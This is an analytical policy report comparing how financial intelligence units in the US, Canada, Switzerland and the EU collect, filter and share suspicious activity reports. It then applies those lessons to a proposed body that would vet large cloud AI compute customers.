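The main argument against extending *Miller* is that people can't realistically avoid using banks for ordinary things such as paying rent. The Supreme Court has accepted similar reasoning about phones. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to apply the doctrine to long-term records of a phone's location, though it said it left *Miller* in place. It went further in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about a "geofence" warrant, which police use to ask a technology company which phones were near a crime scene. The court ruled 6–3 that obtaining this information is a search even when it covers only a limited time, as WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment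 Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Critics also argue that reporting by banks differs from what happened to Miller. The agents in his case had a suspect and asked for his records, whereas banks today must monitor all their customers and send the government names it never asked about. Reporting has also grown without any decision by Congress to expand it, because the $10,000 threshold for cash reports has not changed in more than fifty years. Adjusted for inflation, it would be nearly $75,000 today, according to the House Judiciary Committee. Two years before he wrote the *Miller* opinion, Justice Lewis Powell voted to uphold the reporting law but warned that extending it significantly would raise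 substantial constitutional questions.

These arguments have not yet persuaded the courts to protect bank customers. A judge could accept *Chatrie* and still follow *Miller*, because a phone's location can reveal where someone sleeps and worships whether or not they buy anything, while a suspicious activity report covers selected transactions in which the bank took part. In 2024 a federal appeals court followed *Miller* when it rejected a claim by a customer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase after the tax authority had obtained the customer's records.

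FinCEN has had more trouble defending a March 2025 order that made money transmitters and similar businesses near the Mexican border report cash transactions above $200. In May 2025 a federal judge in San Antonio blocked the order for ten Texas businesses and found that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment, according to the Institute for Justice's *Federal Court Halts Ruinous Financial Surveillance for Texas Money Services Businesses* (2025), a release from the businesses' lawyers. FinCEN later raised the threshold to $1,000. In July 2026 an appeals court upheld a similar injunction in southern California by two votes to one (ABA Banking Journal's *Ninth Circuit affirms preliminary injunction against FinCEN’s border Geographic Targeting Order* (2026)). McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* explains that the court ruled this way because FinCEN had imposed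 a broad rule without first asking for public comments. FinCEN could take comments and issue the same rule again. Both rulings are preliminary, and the cases were brought by the businesses that had to file the reports, not by their customers, who would have had to overcome *Miller*.

### Canada limits what leaves the unit better than what enters it

Canada has no equivalent of the *Miller* rule. Its Supreme Court held in 2014, for example, that people can expect privacy in the subscriber details they give an internet provider. Without such a rule, Parliament had to design its reporting system with the protection against unreasonable search in section 8 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms in mind. Banks report to FINTRAC without a warrant, but FINTRAC cannot prosecute anyone and needs reasonable grounds for suspicion before it tells police anything.

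This protection is still weaker than a warrant. Before an ordinary police search, the Charter normally requires an independent person who can act judicially to find reasonable grounds to believe there is evidence of an offence. FINTRAC is not a court, and it needs only grounds for suspicion, which is a lower standard than belief. The baker in Toronto is better off than he would be in Chicago, because someone outside the police must find those grounds before the police see his report. But he can't contest the decision and probably won't learn of it.

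Canada's Privacy Commissioner has audited FINTRAC several times, and the main problem was the information FINTRAC received. The 2009 audit found that FINTRAC held personal information it did not need and should not have received, including reports that did not meet the legal requirements for reporting. The commissioner recommended that FINTRAC delete this material and screen new reports better. FINTRAC promised to improve its screening, but a 2013 follow-up found limited progress, and the 2017 audit again found reports that FINTRAC should not have kept.

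FINTRAC can't stop a nervous bank from reporting too much, so it doesn't deserve all the blame, but it does control what it keeps. Fifteen years is a long time to store a report that the law never required, even if no police officer reads it. The commissioner's findings also make it harder to defend mass reporting by pointing to the strict test applied later, because that test protects only against disclosure.

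### Which European law applies?

The EU has two data protection laws that could govern a financial intelligence unit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most organisations, while a 2016 directive covers police and other authorities when they deal with crime. A unit that analyses possible crimes but cannot investigate them could fall under either. In 2020 the legal scholar Foivi Mouzakiti described units as stuck in the middle between the two, and in 2022 Teresa Quintel, another data protection scholar, still found it unclear which law applied. Countries have chosen differently, often depending on whether their unit belongs to the police, so a report about a person may come under different rules when it is sent to another country.

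The choice matters to the baker, though neither law is better for him in every way. The GDPR generally gives people stronger rights to learn what data an organisation holds about them, but countries may restrict those rights to protect investigations. The police directive allows more secrecy, but it also requires automated systems to log who looked at a record and when, and authorities to distinguish suspects from victims and witnesses as far as possible. Those duties would be useful in a database where people appear for such different reasons.

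Christa Polfers, speaking for Germany's data protection commissioner, raised a more basic objection at the Bundestag hearing. She said the law gave the German unit a blanket power to process personal data. The Constitutional Court had ruled that February, in a case about automated analysis by police, that legislation must limit the kinds of data, the amount and the methods. Polfers found no such limits in the government's bill.

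She also thought the bill's ban on publishing details of the unit's risk scoring went too far. She accepted that the unit should not warn money launderers, but her office already inspects the intelligence services, and courts can examine secret material in private. She argued that an independent inspector must be able to defend the rights of reported people, who can hardly do so themselves. Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a law professor, added that the bill said too little about deletion and did not require the unit to replace names with codes where possible.

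The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering directive, most of which member states must put into national law by July 2027, requires every unit to appoint a fundamental rights officer. The officer advises staff and can give an opinion on whether an activity respects people's rights. These opinions don't bind the unit, and the officer may be an existing member of staff, so how well this safeguard works will depend largely on whether the head of the unit listens to the officer.

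The accompanying regulation could do more for customers who lose their accounts. If a bank uses an automated system to help decide whether to keep a customer, a person must be meaningfully involved, and the customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. But this right does not extend to suspicious activity reports, so a bank that closes an account because of such a report may still have to withhold the reason from the customer.

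### What congressional investigators found

In 2024, the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published two staff reports on financial surveillance. Republicans controlled both bodies, and the reports' language is partisan, but investigators reviewed more than 48,000 pages of documents and interviewed officials.

Investigators found that thousands of officials could read Americans' financial reports without a warrant. FinCEN told them that its search tool had 14,415 registered users in 2023, though the December report also gives a figure of at least 25,000. About 27,000 more people had access through the nine agencies that hold their own copies of the database.

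The investigation began after a whistleblower disclosed that Bank of America had voluntarily given the FBI the names of everyone who used one of its cards in the Washington area around the time of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The list resembles the one police sought in *Chatrie*, which covered phones instead of payment cards. The Supreme Court now treats the request for phone data as a search under the Fourth Amendment, but *Miller* still leaves card data without that protection.

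The committee also accused the FBI of using suspicious activity reports to avoid legal process. The FBI normally needs a subpoena or something similar to see a customer's records. According to the December report, agents instead told banks about people or activities they considered suspicious and encouraged the banks to report them. The FBI could read the resulting reports without any such process, but at least one bank insisted on legal process.

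This is the committee's most serious finding about the reporting system, because it reverses the order in which suspicion is supposed to arise. A filtering unit might have blocked some of the resulting reports if it had judged them independently. It could not have blocked Bank of America's list, which went straight to the FBI.

The committee's argument about the reasons banks gave for reporting is much weaker. Banks chose "other suspicious activities" for 3.17 million entries in 2023 and terrorist financing for 1,500, and the committee concluded that these reports were disconnected from the law's purpose. But the form's "other suspicious activities" heading includes identity theft, human trafficking and the financial exploitation of old people. Congress also meant the reports to be useful in tax and regulatory cases, so a report can serve the law's purpose without a link to terrorism.

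### The case for wide access

Treasury told the committee that strong confidentiality rules protect the reports, and that the bank is responsible for deciding whether a transaction is suspicious. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, argued in September 2025 that the reports give investigators critical information about drug cartels, human traffickers and terrorists (*Statement by FinCEN Director Andrea M. Gacki*). FinCEN receives hundreds of reports a month about alleged child sexual abuse material, and they often identify the buyers. Gacki acknowledged that reporting burdens individuals as well as banks. Guy Ficco, who heads the IRS's criminal investigators, called the data "often the first signal that something isn't right" (IRS, 2026).

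Defenders can also argue that fast investigations help victims. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN's programme for recovering stolen money helped foreign partners freeze $182.2 million, of which $95.5 million went back to victims that year. This is a good argument for letting units exchange information quickly, but a weaker one for letting thousands of officials search the reports, because FinCEN runs the programme itself by contacting its foreign counterparts.

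The best reply to the privacy critics is that a search for a known suspect may intrude less than alternatives such as surveillance or subpoenas to several banks. But that doesn't justify software that compares every report with an agency's files, or explain why agencies need to keep their own copies of reports on people they aren't investigating.

### The FinCEN Files

The best-known leak of suspicious activity reports came from inside FinCEN. Natalie Mayflower Edwards, a senior adviser there, began passing reports to a BuzzFeed News journalist in 2017. In September 2020, BuzzFeed, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and more than 100 other news organisations published the FinCEN Files, a series of stories based on over 2,100 reports. The reports described about $2 trillion in transactions between 1999 and 2017, and the journalists showed that large banks had kept moving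 money for customers they had reported. Edwards, who regarded herself as a whistleblower, had pleaded guilty to conspiracy in January 2020, and a judge sentenced her to six months in prison in 2021.

The stories were of great public interest, but the leak also exposed people to untested suspicions. A bank's confidential report on a customer may contain a guess, and once newspapers print it, the customer has to answer an accusation that no prosecutor has made.

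A closed database would not have stopped Edwards, because she worked for the unit, but it would have stopped John Fry, an analyst at the tax authority. In 2018 Fry looked up reports on Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former personal lawyer, and gave details to Michael Avenatti, a lawyer on the other side of a dispute with Trump. Fry pleaded guilty and received probation and a fine.

Each additional user slightly raises the risk of a leak. Suppose each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking reports in a given year. With 40,000 users, a leak would happen about every two and a half years on average, compared with about every 200 years with 500 users. The 1 in 100,000 figure is invented, and real users differ a great deal, but the ratio between the two results doesn't depend on the figure chosen. Logs help catch the person responsible and may deter others, but they can't make a published report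 secret again.

Reports can also reach politicians lawfully. In 2025 Treasury promised to cooperate with a House committee that wanted financial records for its investigation of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The committee had already published other records from that investigation. Some years earlier, when the committee's chairman, James Comer, sought reports on Joe Biden's family, Treasury warned him that leaks of raw reports can unfairly damage reputations.

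### New uses for old reports

Governments can also start using the reports for purposes that customers, and perhaps the banks, did not expect. Tax is the oldest example, but the United States' reporting law has always covered it, so immigration enforcement is a clearer one.

In November 2025 FinCEN urged financial institutions to report suspicious cross-border transfers involving undocumented immigrants. In June 2026 it and three banking regulators issued the *Joint Advisory on Non-Work Authorized Populations and Their Employers*, after President Trump signed an executive order on the subject in May. The advisory lists 18 warning signs of schemes to employ people without permission to work, and the agencies ask banks to mark their reports with a special code. In *FinCEN Asks Financial Institutions to Detect and Report Illicit Activity*, the Treasury Department also encourages banks to send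 tips about employers to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

ICE was one of the nine agencies that held copies of FinCEN's database in 2023. If it still has its copy, it can find every report that carries the code without anyone at FinCEN having to decide whether a particular worker's name should go to immigration officers.

Much of the advisory concerns ordinary financial crime that banks would have had to report under any administration. It describes labour brokers who set up shell companies, cash employers' cheques and pay workers without deducting tax. Banks reported more than $2.5 billion in suspicious activity linked to such schemes in 2025, and one scheme cost the government over $38 million.

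Less evidence supports the advice on individual customers. The advisory suggests that banks consider whether opening an account with an individual taxpayer identification number is a risk factor. The tax authority gives this number to people who can't get a Social Security number, and many of them have it because they pay tax. Hussein and Sweet (2026) note in *Treasury warns banks of 'red flags'* that banks have never collected their customers' immigration status, so there are no reliable figures on how risky these customers are. They also report that the executive order was milder than banks had feared, because it did not make them collect citizenship information, but that it discourages people without legal status from using banks. That would harm people whom no bank has reported, and push more wages into cash, which is harder to trace.

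FinCEN has also used its powers against benefits fraud. According to American Banker's *Banks effectively deputized in Trump's immigration fight*, after a $300 million fraud involving a child nutrition programme in Minnesota, it ordered banks and money transmitters in the counties around Minneapolis and St. Paul to report transfers abroad of $3,000 or more. The order covers transfers by a parent paying a daughter's tuition in Canada as well as by someone hiding stolen benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the president wanted to extend the Minnesota model to the whole country.

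Old reports can also be used for new purposes. In December 2025 Bessent announced that FinCEN was searching more than a million cash reports and 87,000 suspicious activity reports for leads. The search led to investigations of six money services businesses and over 50 letters to others. The same method would work on customers, though this search targeted the businesses themselves.

A filter keeps reports from being used for new purposes only if the law limits what the unit may disclose and the government respects that limit. Canada's law lets its unit, FINTRAC, disclose reports for only a few purposes, so FINTRAC would withhold many reports that an American agency could look up. But the Canadian government bypassed FINTRAC in February 2022, when it invoked emergency powers against protesters who had blocked streets in Ottawa and border crossings. Police gave names directly to banks, which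 froze about 280 accounts, and an emergency order required banks to report those customers' assets to the federal police or the intelligence service. FINTRAC's disclosure test did not apply to these exchanges. In 2024, long after the banks had unfrozen the accounts, a federal judge ruled that the order had violated the Charter's protection against unreasonable search.

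## Can a unit answer police questions without opening its files?

Yes, as long as police can name the person they are asking about. The unit or the banks can confirm a match and withhold the documents until police justify a fuller request. Such a check can't lead police to someone they have never heard of, and even a one-word answer reveals something about the person. The United States, Switzerland and the EU each have such an arrangement, and the main difference is who learns which people police are asking about.

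### Asking every American bank at once

American agents can search FinCEN's database themselves, but the database won't show a suspect's account at a bank that has never reported him. Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets an agency find such accounts by questioning thousands of financial institutions through FinCEN.

If the FBI suspects the baker of laundering drug money, it must first certify to FinCEN in writing that its suspicion is reasonable and based on credible evidence. The federal regulation *Information sharing between government agencies and financial institutions* (eCFR) also requires the FBI to name a contact person and give enough detail to distinguish the baker from others with the same name. In money laundering cases, the agency must also certify that the matter is significant and that it could not find the information by traditional methods, according to FinCEN's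 *Supporting Statement*, a filing about the programme's burden.

If FinCEN approves the request, it posts the baker's name, address and other details on a secure portal, which it updates every two weeks. Institutions then have two weeks to search for accounts he held in the past 12 months and transactions he made in the past six. Those that find nothing don't reply. The rule calls for details such as account numbers when there is a match, but in the procedure FinCEN describes, the institution only ticks a box next to the name.

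The FBI now knows which banks to approach, but it has no documents. A match is only a lead, and the requesting agency needs a subpoena or other legal process to obtain the bank's records (FinCEN, 2025). This is stricter than the rule for suspicious activity reports, whose supporting documents a bank must hand over on request.

In fiscal 2025, 114 agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organisations, according to FinCEN. The requests went to 13,887 institutions and produced 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject. If every institution received every name, only about one search in 1,500 found a match. In the other searches, an institution learned that the police suspected someone it had no recent dealings with.

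That is the main drawback of the arrangement. Institutions must keep the request secret and may use the names for only a few purposes, but one of these is deciding whether to open or keep an account. The rule doesn't require a bank to turn the baker away, but few banks would want a customer whom the FBI suspects of money laundering. A bank he has never used could refuse him an account, and he might not find out why.

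Banks also have to rule out people whose details merely resemble a suspect's. Six of the organisations that commented on the programme in late 2025 asked FinCEN to require more identifying details, because false matches took up too much staff time. From February 2003 to August 2005, FinCEN counted 941 of 22,458 matches as inconclusive, or about 4%. Investigators followed up with 1,054 grand jury subpoenas. By the end of that period they had made 77 arrests and obtained 10 convictions, though many of the cases were probably still open.

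FinCEN estimates that searching for names costs institutions about $67 million a year, assuming about 580 names a year and four minutes' work on each. The number of names reported for fiscal 2025 was 12 times as high, though the two counts may measure different things. If the higher count is right, four minutes per name would cost about $700 million a year, but banks with automated searches probably spend much less time on each.

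### Asking the Swiss unit

In Switzerland, authorised officials can query the financial intelligence unit, MROS, instead of the banks, which learn nothing about the inquiry. An official enters a name, company, account number or cryptocurrency wallet address, and the system shows only whether it is in MROS's database. Practitioners call this a hit/no-hit query. After a hit, the official can decide whether to formally request the information.

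MROS bases these queries on Article 35, paragraph 2, of the Anti-Money Laundering Act. According to the text on droit-bilingue.ch, this paragraph has allowed the unit since January 2023 to exchange information through a retrieval procedure with prosecution authorities and several supervisors, including the financial market regulator FINMA. The paragraph doesn't limit answers to yes or no, so that limit must come from more detailed rules or from the way MROS designed the system. It may therefore be easier to relax than a limit in the act.

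MROS introduced the queries to reduce the number of formal requests and the work they cause on both sides. Formal requests nevertheless rose by 11% in 2025. The queries may still have limited the rise, because the database also grew quickly. But an easy preliminary check can also increase the number of requests, since officials can use it to learn which ones are worth making.

### Comparing lists across the EU

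If a unit sent a name to all its counterparts abroad to ask whether they had a file on that person, most would have nothing but would still learn of the suspicion. EU units can avoid this on FIU.net, their secure network for exchanging information. EU law requires that they be able to compare the data they make available there on a hit/no-hit basis.

Ma3tch is the tool associated with this. The blog post *fintracer and friends* (2023) classes it as a form of private set intersection, which covers methods for finding the entries two lists share without revealing the rest. According to FCInet, a separate network for tax and financial crime investigators that uses the same tool, an agency selects some of its data, converts them into a coded "match filter" and decides who gets it. The recipient then compares the filter with its own data.

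In a much simplified version, the Dutch unit has a list of 100 people and uses a fixed formula to turn each person's name and birth date into a number from 1 to 1,000, which is called hashing. It marks those numbers in a row of 1,000 boxes and sends the row, without any names, to the French unit, which applies the same formula to its own list. If the baker's number is 417 and box 417 is empty, he isn't on the Dutch list, at least not under the same spelling. If the box is marked, he may be on it, and the French unit can ask the Dutch unit about him by name.

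The match is probable, not certain, because different people can have the same number. The 100 Dutch names will fill about 95 boxes, so if the French unit checks 1,000 people who are not on the Dutch list, about 95 of them will match by chance. With a million boxes, there would probably be no false matches.

But false matches also protect the people on the list, because a filter precise enough to avoid them would come close to revealing the list itself. France has roughly 70 million inhabitants, so with 1,000 boxes about 70,000 people share each number, and a marked box reveals almost nothing about any one of them. With a million boxes, only about 70 people share each number. With a trillion, nearly everyone has their own number, and the French unit could run the formula on a population register to see which French residents are on the Dutch list.

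### Who should host the network?

Even a network that shares only coded lists needs someone to run it. Europol, the EU's police agency, hosted FIU.net from 2016. In December 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, concluded that this broke the law governing Europol, which allowed the agency to process data only about certain categories of people, such as suspects. Financial intelligence units exchange data about people whom a bank has reported but nobody has accused of a crime. The supervisor banned Europol from administering the network but suspended the ban for a year so that the units could keep using it.

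The objection concerned Europol's role as technical administrator, so it didn't depend on any Europol officer having read a report. A body can therefore breach data protection rules just by running the system, which matters when designing an intermediary.

The European Commission took over the network and launched a new version on 3 February 2025. Europol uses it too, according to Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025). The European Union's *Transitional management of FIU.net* (2024), an article of the anti-money-laundering directive, gives the Commission until 10 July 2027 to transfer the network to the EU's new Authority for Anti-Money Laundering (AMLA) in Frankfurt. AMLA's *Single Programming Document 2026-2028* (2026) scheduled a detailed transfer plan for the end of 2026.

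AMLA will host the network, but its staff won't be free to search the units' data. When they support a joint analysis by several units, a European Union (2024) regulation requires them to get every participating unit's express consent before comparing those units' data with anyone else's. After a hit, they may share the underlying information only as far as its provider allows. AMLA may also suspend a unit's access over concerns about security or the unit's independence.

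### What a bare "yes" gives away

A "yes" from a unit's database suggests that a bank has reported the person, which the ban on tipping off is meant to keep secret. A corrupt official could query a friend's name and warn him if the answer was "yes", and a "no" would be just as useful to the friend.

The answer also changes how an officer sees a suspect. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 10% chance that the baker launders money, and that 30% of launderers but only 3% of honest business owners are in the database. A yes raises the officer's estimate to 53%, while a no lowers it only to about 7%. The percentages are invented, but either answer should change the officer's estimate unless honest people are as likely as launderers to be in the database.

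Confirming only that a person appears in the files can harm an innocent person more than sharing the full report. Many fraud reports name the victim, which is clear to an officer who reads the report, but one who learns only that there is a match may assume that the bank suspected the person. A unit could reduce this problem by also telling the officer the person's role in the file, though this would reveal a little more.

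An agency that asks many questions can learn far more than a single answer would reveal, even if the unit never opens a file. An agency with the names of all 50,000 residents of a town could query each of them and, at one query a second, have a complete list of those on file within 14 hours. Querying account numbers would show which bank a report probably concerned. Repeating the same queries every month would show roughly when each new name arrived.

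Requiring a reason for every query is the most direct protection. Under section 314(a), an agency must certify that it suspects each person it asks about, which it could not honestly do for a whole town. But the requirement can become a formality if officers paste in the same reason each time and nobody checks it against the case.

Limits on the number of queries work even when an agency gives false reasons for its queries. They have to apply to the whole agency, because otherwise colleagues can divide a long list among themselves. FinCEN also limits what each request requires of a bank. After an early moratorium on section 314(a) requests, it restricted searches to specific records and normally required only one search per request, so a bank doesn't have to keep watching for the name.

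Logs record who asked about whom, and they can expose fishing even if each query looks harmless on its own. An officer who asks about real suspects should get many hits, while one who works through a town's residents will get few. A low hit rate doesn't prove misuse, but it can help an auditor decide which officers' queries to examine. The unit should keep the log itself, because an agency that misuses the system has little reason to report it.

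These controls are harder to apply to filters like those on FIU.net. MROS can count the questions it receives, but a unit that holds another unit's filter can test any number of names without asking anyone. Protection then depends on software that restricts and records such tests, or on a filter coarse enough to produce false matches.

### How much judgement is left?

None of these systems can establish whether a suspicion is sound. Under section 314(a), the agency supplies the suspicion, and the bank checks only whether it has dealt with the person. In Switzerland, a hit may lead to a report that MROS analysts decided not to forward or had not yet read. The official can then request that report, so the query partly undoes MROS's selection, though MROS still decides how to respond.

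Yes-or-no answers could still replace a lot of routine work. Most of the Dutch unit's files come from matches with registered suspects, and police could find most of those by asking about the suspects. Canadian police would also learn quickly whether their unit has anything worth waiting for. Analysts could then spend more time on cases nobody has asked about, which a query system can't find.

The EU is automating a different decision, namely which reports a unit should send to another member state. Criteria that AMLA (2026) put out for consultation in July would let FIU.net select these reports and send either the whole report or a set of key data from it. AMLA expects this to reduce over-sharing, under-sharing and case-by-case judgement.

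Under a second draft, AMLA's *Final Report Draft Implementing Technical Standards* (2026), the standard form would let the receiving unit pass information on to other authorities, including the police, unless the sending unit chose a stricter option and explained why. AMLA acknowledged that making secrecy the default would be more secure, but rejected that option because units would have to keep asking each other for consent.

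If the Commission adopts both drafts, the network that lets units compare names without revealing their lists will also send many reports abroad automatically. A Dutch bank's report about the baker could reach the French unit before any Dutch analyst had judged whether the bank was right. The French unit would normally be free to give it to the police.

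## What does the record imply for a body that vets cloud compute customers?

The record suggests that a body that vets cloud compute customers could be useful, but only if regulators can see more than its conclusions. If every cloud provider sent it information, it could add up the compute that one customer rents from several providers, which no provider can do alone. But where a financial intelligence unit does not share the raw reports it receives, as in Canada now and in Germany until 2022, investigators have waited months for information and had no way to tell what the unit had missed.

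### From bank checks to an intermediary

Under the proposal, cloud providers would check every customer who wants to rent a large amount of AI computing power, or "compute". Suppose a drug-discovery company in Singapore wants 10,000 AI chips for a month. The provider would find out who owns the company and what it plans to do with the chips, then send the details to an intermediary. Analysts there would compare them with records from other providers and with any government data they are allowed to use. The regulator would learn only whether the company was a cause for concern, and would not see its ownership papers, bills or research plans.

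This idea grew out of proposals that had no separate intermediary. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud providers to check customers who use more than a set number of computing operations, much as banks check theirs. Providers would keep records and report any customer who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. A team in the Commerce Department would run the scheme.

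Egan and Heim thought cloud access was easier to control than chips, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip. They also saw no loss of privacy, since providers already know how much compute each customer uses. Providers do know those totals, but requiring them to ask about customers' owners and research plans will give them new information.

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues use the word "intermediary" for cloud providers, so a separate vetting body would be a second layer between the customer and the government.

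Later papers add detail. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have governments or an international body require providers to record what AI projects their large customers intend to run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a customer whom one provider refuses can split the work among several others, or go abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of each customer's total use, with a formula from Heim and colleagues:

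operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

If each of the Singapore company's chips can do 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed for 30 days, the chips do about 10^25 operations in total. If the company instead rents 2,500 chips from each of four providers, each provider sees only a quarter of that total. Training a single model across four companies' data centers would be slow and awkward, but a customer could easily divide several smaller jobs among them. *Near-Term Verification Methods* therefore suggests a platform on which providers share information, which is similar to the proposed intermediary.

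All this work borrows from banking, mainly from banks' checks on their customers. *Toward a Global Regime* calls compute checks a "natural extension" of the method's "success in finance". "Success" is too strong a word, given that Dutch auditors concluded in 2026 that the results of their country's system were unknown. The comparison also leaves out what should happen to a suspicion after a provider reports it, and financial intelligence units have more than thirty years' experience of that.

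### The law in December 2026

Commerce published its own plan in January 2024, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls. The plan would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would have kept most of that information and sent Commerce an annual certificate that described their checks and gave details of foreign accounts whose holders they could not verify.

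A foreign customer training a large AI model would have triggered a much fuller report, of the kind called a threshold report in banking. Within 15 days of learning about the training, the provider would have told Commerce the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, as well as the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, and the security arrangements for the finished model.

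The proposal also included something a little like an intermediary. A provider with a good programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, and Commerce would look more favourably on providers that joined a consortium to analyse shared data while protecting privacy. Exempt providers would still have to file the reports on AI training.

Industry disliked the plan. Amazon Web Services argued that the plan could drive customers to foreign providers (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought good security practices would prevent more abuse than identity checks. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's objection that such checks conflict with privacy rules.

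Commerce does not appear to have adopted the proposal or formally withdrawn it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws, lists it as unfinished, based on a copy from March 2025. The reports on AI training lost their legal basis when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind them on his first day back in office. The identity checks rest on a 2021 order, and a Federal Register (2026) notice continued the national emergency on which that order depends. The 2023 order only required Commerce to propose rules, although *Hardware-Level Governance* treats it as a precedent that imposed identity checks.

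Since then the government has concentrated on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center that will rent out a significant amount of compute to companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Those that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Ordinary recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

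The rule counts compute differently from the academic proposals. It measures the capacity a data center makes available, while Egan and Heim wanted to count the operations a customer carries out. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the size of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

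The limit applies to a single data center or a group of linked ones. A Chinese company could apparently rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators, and none of them would see the total.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Singapore company rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese companies. An earlier Commerce rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, covers chips that the government allows into China. It permits their export only if the recipient carries out "rigorous" customer checks to keep out unauthorised remote users.

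Two bills would go further. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler, has passed the House and would extend export controls on physical chips to cover their remote use. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The EU's AI Act instead requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations.

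| Measure | Status | What cloud providers do or would do | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal of January 2024 | Not adopted | Verify foreign customers; report large training runs within 15 days | Commerce |
| Commerce rule of November 2026 | In force | Identify end users; obtain a licence to serve certain foreign companies above the limit | Commerce |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House | Follow export controls on remote access | Commerce |
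| Cloud Security Act | Introduced | Report suspected misuse if they choose | Commerce |
| EU AI Act | In force | No report on customers; developers report their own models | European Commission |

None of these measures puts a separate body between the provider and the government.

### Where cloud providers resemble banks

A cloud provider, like a bank, has to form a suspicion from incomplete information. It can see the Singapore company's payments and how heavily the company uses its chips, but it usually can't tell a model that designs medicines from one that designs poisons. If the government fines providers heavily for missed cases and never penalises pointless reports, Takáts's model of banks predicts that providers will report almost any customer who could conceivably be a problem.

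Providers also have a financial reason not to report customers, and it is probably stronger than for most banks. A bank loses little by dropping a bakery, but at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the Singapore company would pay its provider about $14 million for the month. The provider may also own part of its customer. In one example in the 2024 proposal, an American company invests in a foreign AI developer partly by giving it credits to use the American company's computers. Nearly all of Australia's wealth managers filed no suspicious activity reports in 2025, which suggests that a legal duty to report may not produce many reports from firms with a few valuable clients.

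Customers of both banks and cloud providers can avoid attention by dividing their business among several firms. Criminals spread cash over several banks, and AUSTRAC found networks of these criminals only after it combined the banks' deposit data. A compute-vetting intermediary could likewise combine providers' usage totals. Finding customers who split their usage is a better reason to create an intermediary than the hope that it will make providers more willing to report, since British and Australian banks file many reports even though police can read them.

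Other agencies would soon want to search the intermediary's records. Export enforcement and intelligence agencies have an interest in who is training large models, and tax and competition authorities might also find uses for the data. Germany closed its FIU database to the police in 2017 and gave many of them automated access five years later. Designers of an intermediary should expect similar pressure after the first serious missed case.

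### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference between banking and cloud compute is the number of customers. Financial intelligence units receive millions of reports because almost everybody has a bank account, but very few organisations rent thousands of AI chips. Even if providers reported every large customer, a modest staff could read all the files. Much of what went wrong in Germany came from the volume of reports, and a body that vets compute customers could avoid that problem unless the government set the reporting threshold very low.

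The files would be more sensitive than most bank reports. A competitor can use the size and dates of a training run to infer how far along a company's next model is. Some large cloud providers also develop AI, so the Singapore company's provider may be its rival. Egan and Heim recommended that the government explain how providers could share information without breaking competition law. A neutral body would reduce this problem, because providers could send it their totals without showing them to each other.

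But a central store would also attract spies and thieves. The November 2026 breach at FinCEN showed the danger of keeping so much data in one place, and the compute plans of every large AI developer would be at least as tempting as FinCEN's records.

Analysts would have few confirmed cases to learn from, too few to reliably train software to recognise dangerous customers. The Dutch unit can match reports with police suspects, but no comparable register of AI misusers exists. An intermediary could check customers against export blacklists, but these would miss a company set up recently to avoid them.

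People also disagree about what the intermediary should look for. Money laundering is a legally defined crime. For compute, the 2024 proposal addressed models that could help in cyberattacks, but left the technical conditions for later rules. The November 2026 rule depends largely on where a customer or its parent company is headquartered, which an analyst can establish from documents with little judgement. It is much harder to judge whether the Singapore company might misuse a drug-discovery model, and two competent analysts could easily disagree.

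The intermediary would never learn of some misuse. According to *Comprehensive AI governance*, dangerous use of finished models, such as searching for weaknesses in software, is unlikely to involve amounts of computing that stand out from ordinary business. A criminal who rents 50 chips would also not be among the large customers.

Time also matters more. The Singapore company's training run lasts 30 days, while Canada's unit took an average of 112 days to answer the police. By then the company could have finished its model and copied it elsewhere. But providers have an advantage over banks, because they control the chips throughout the run and can stop it while somebody checks.

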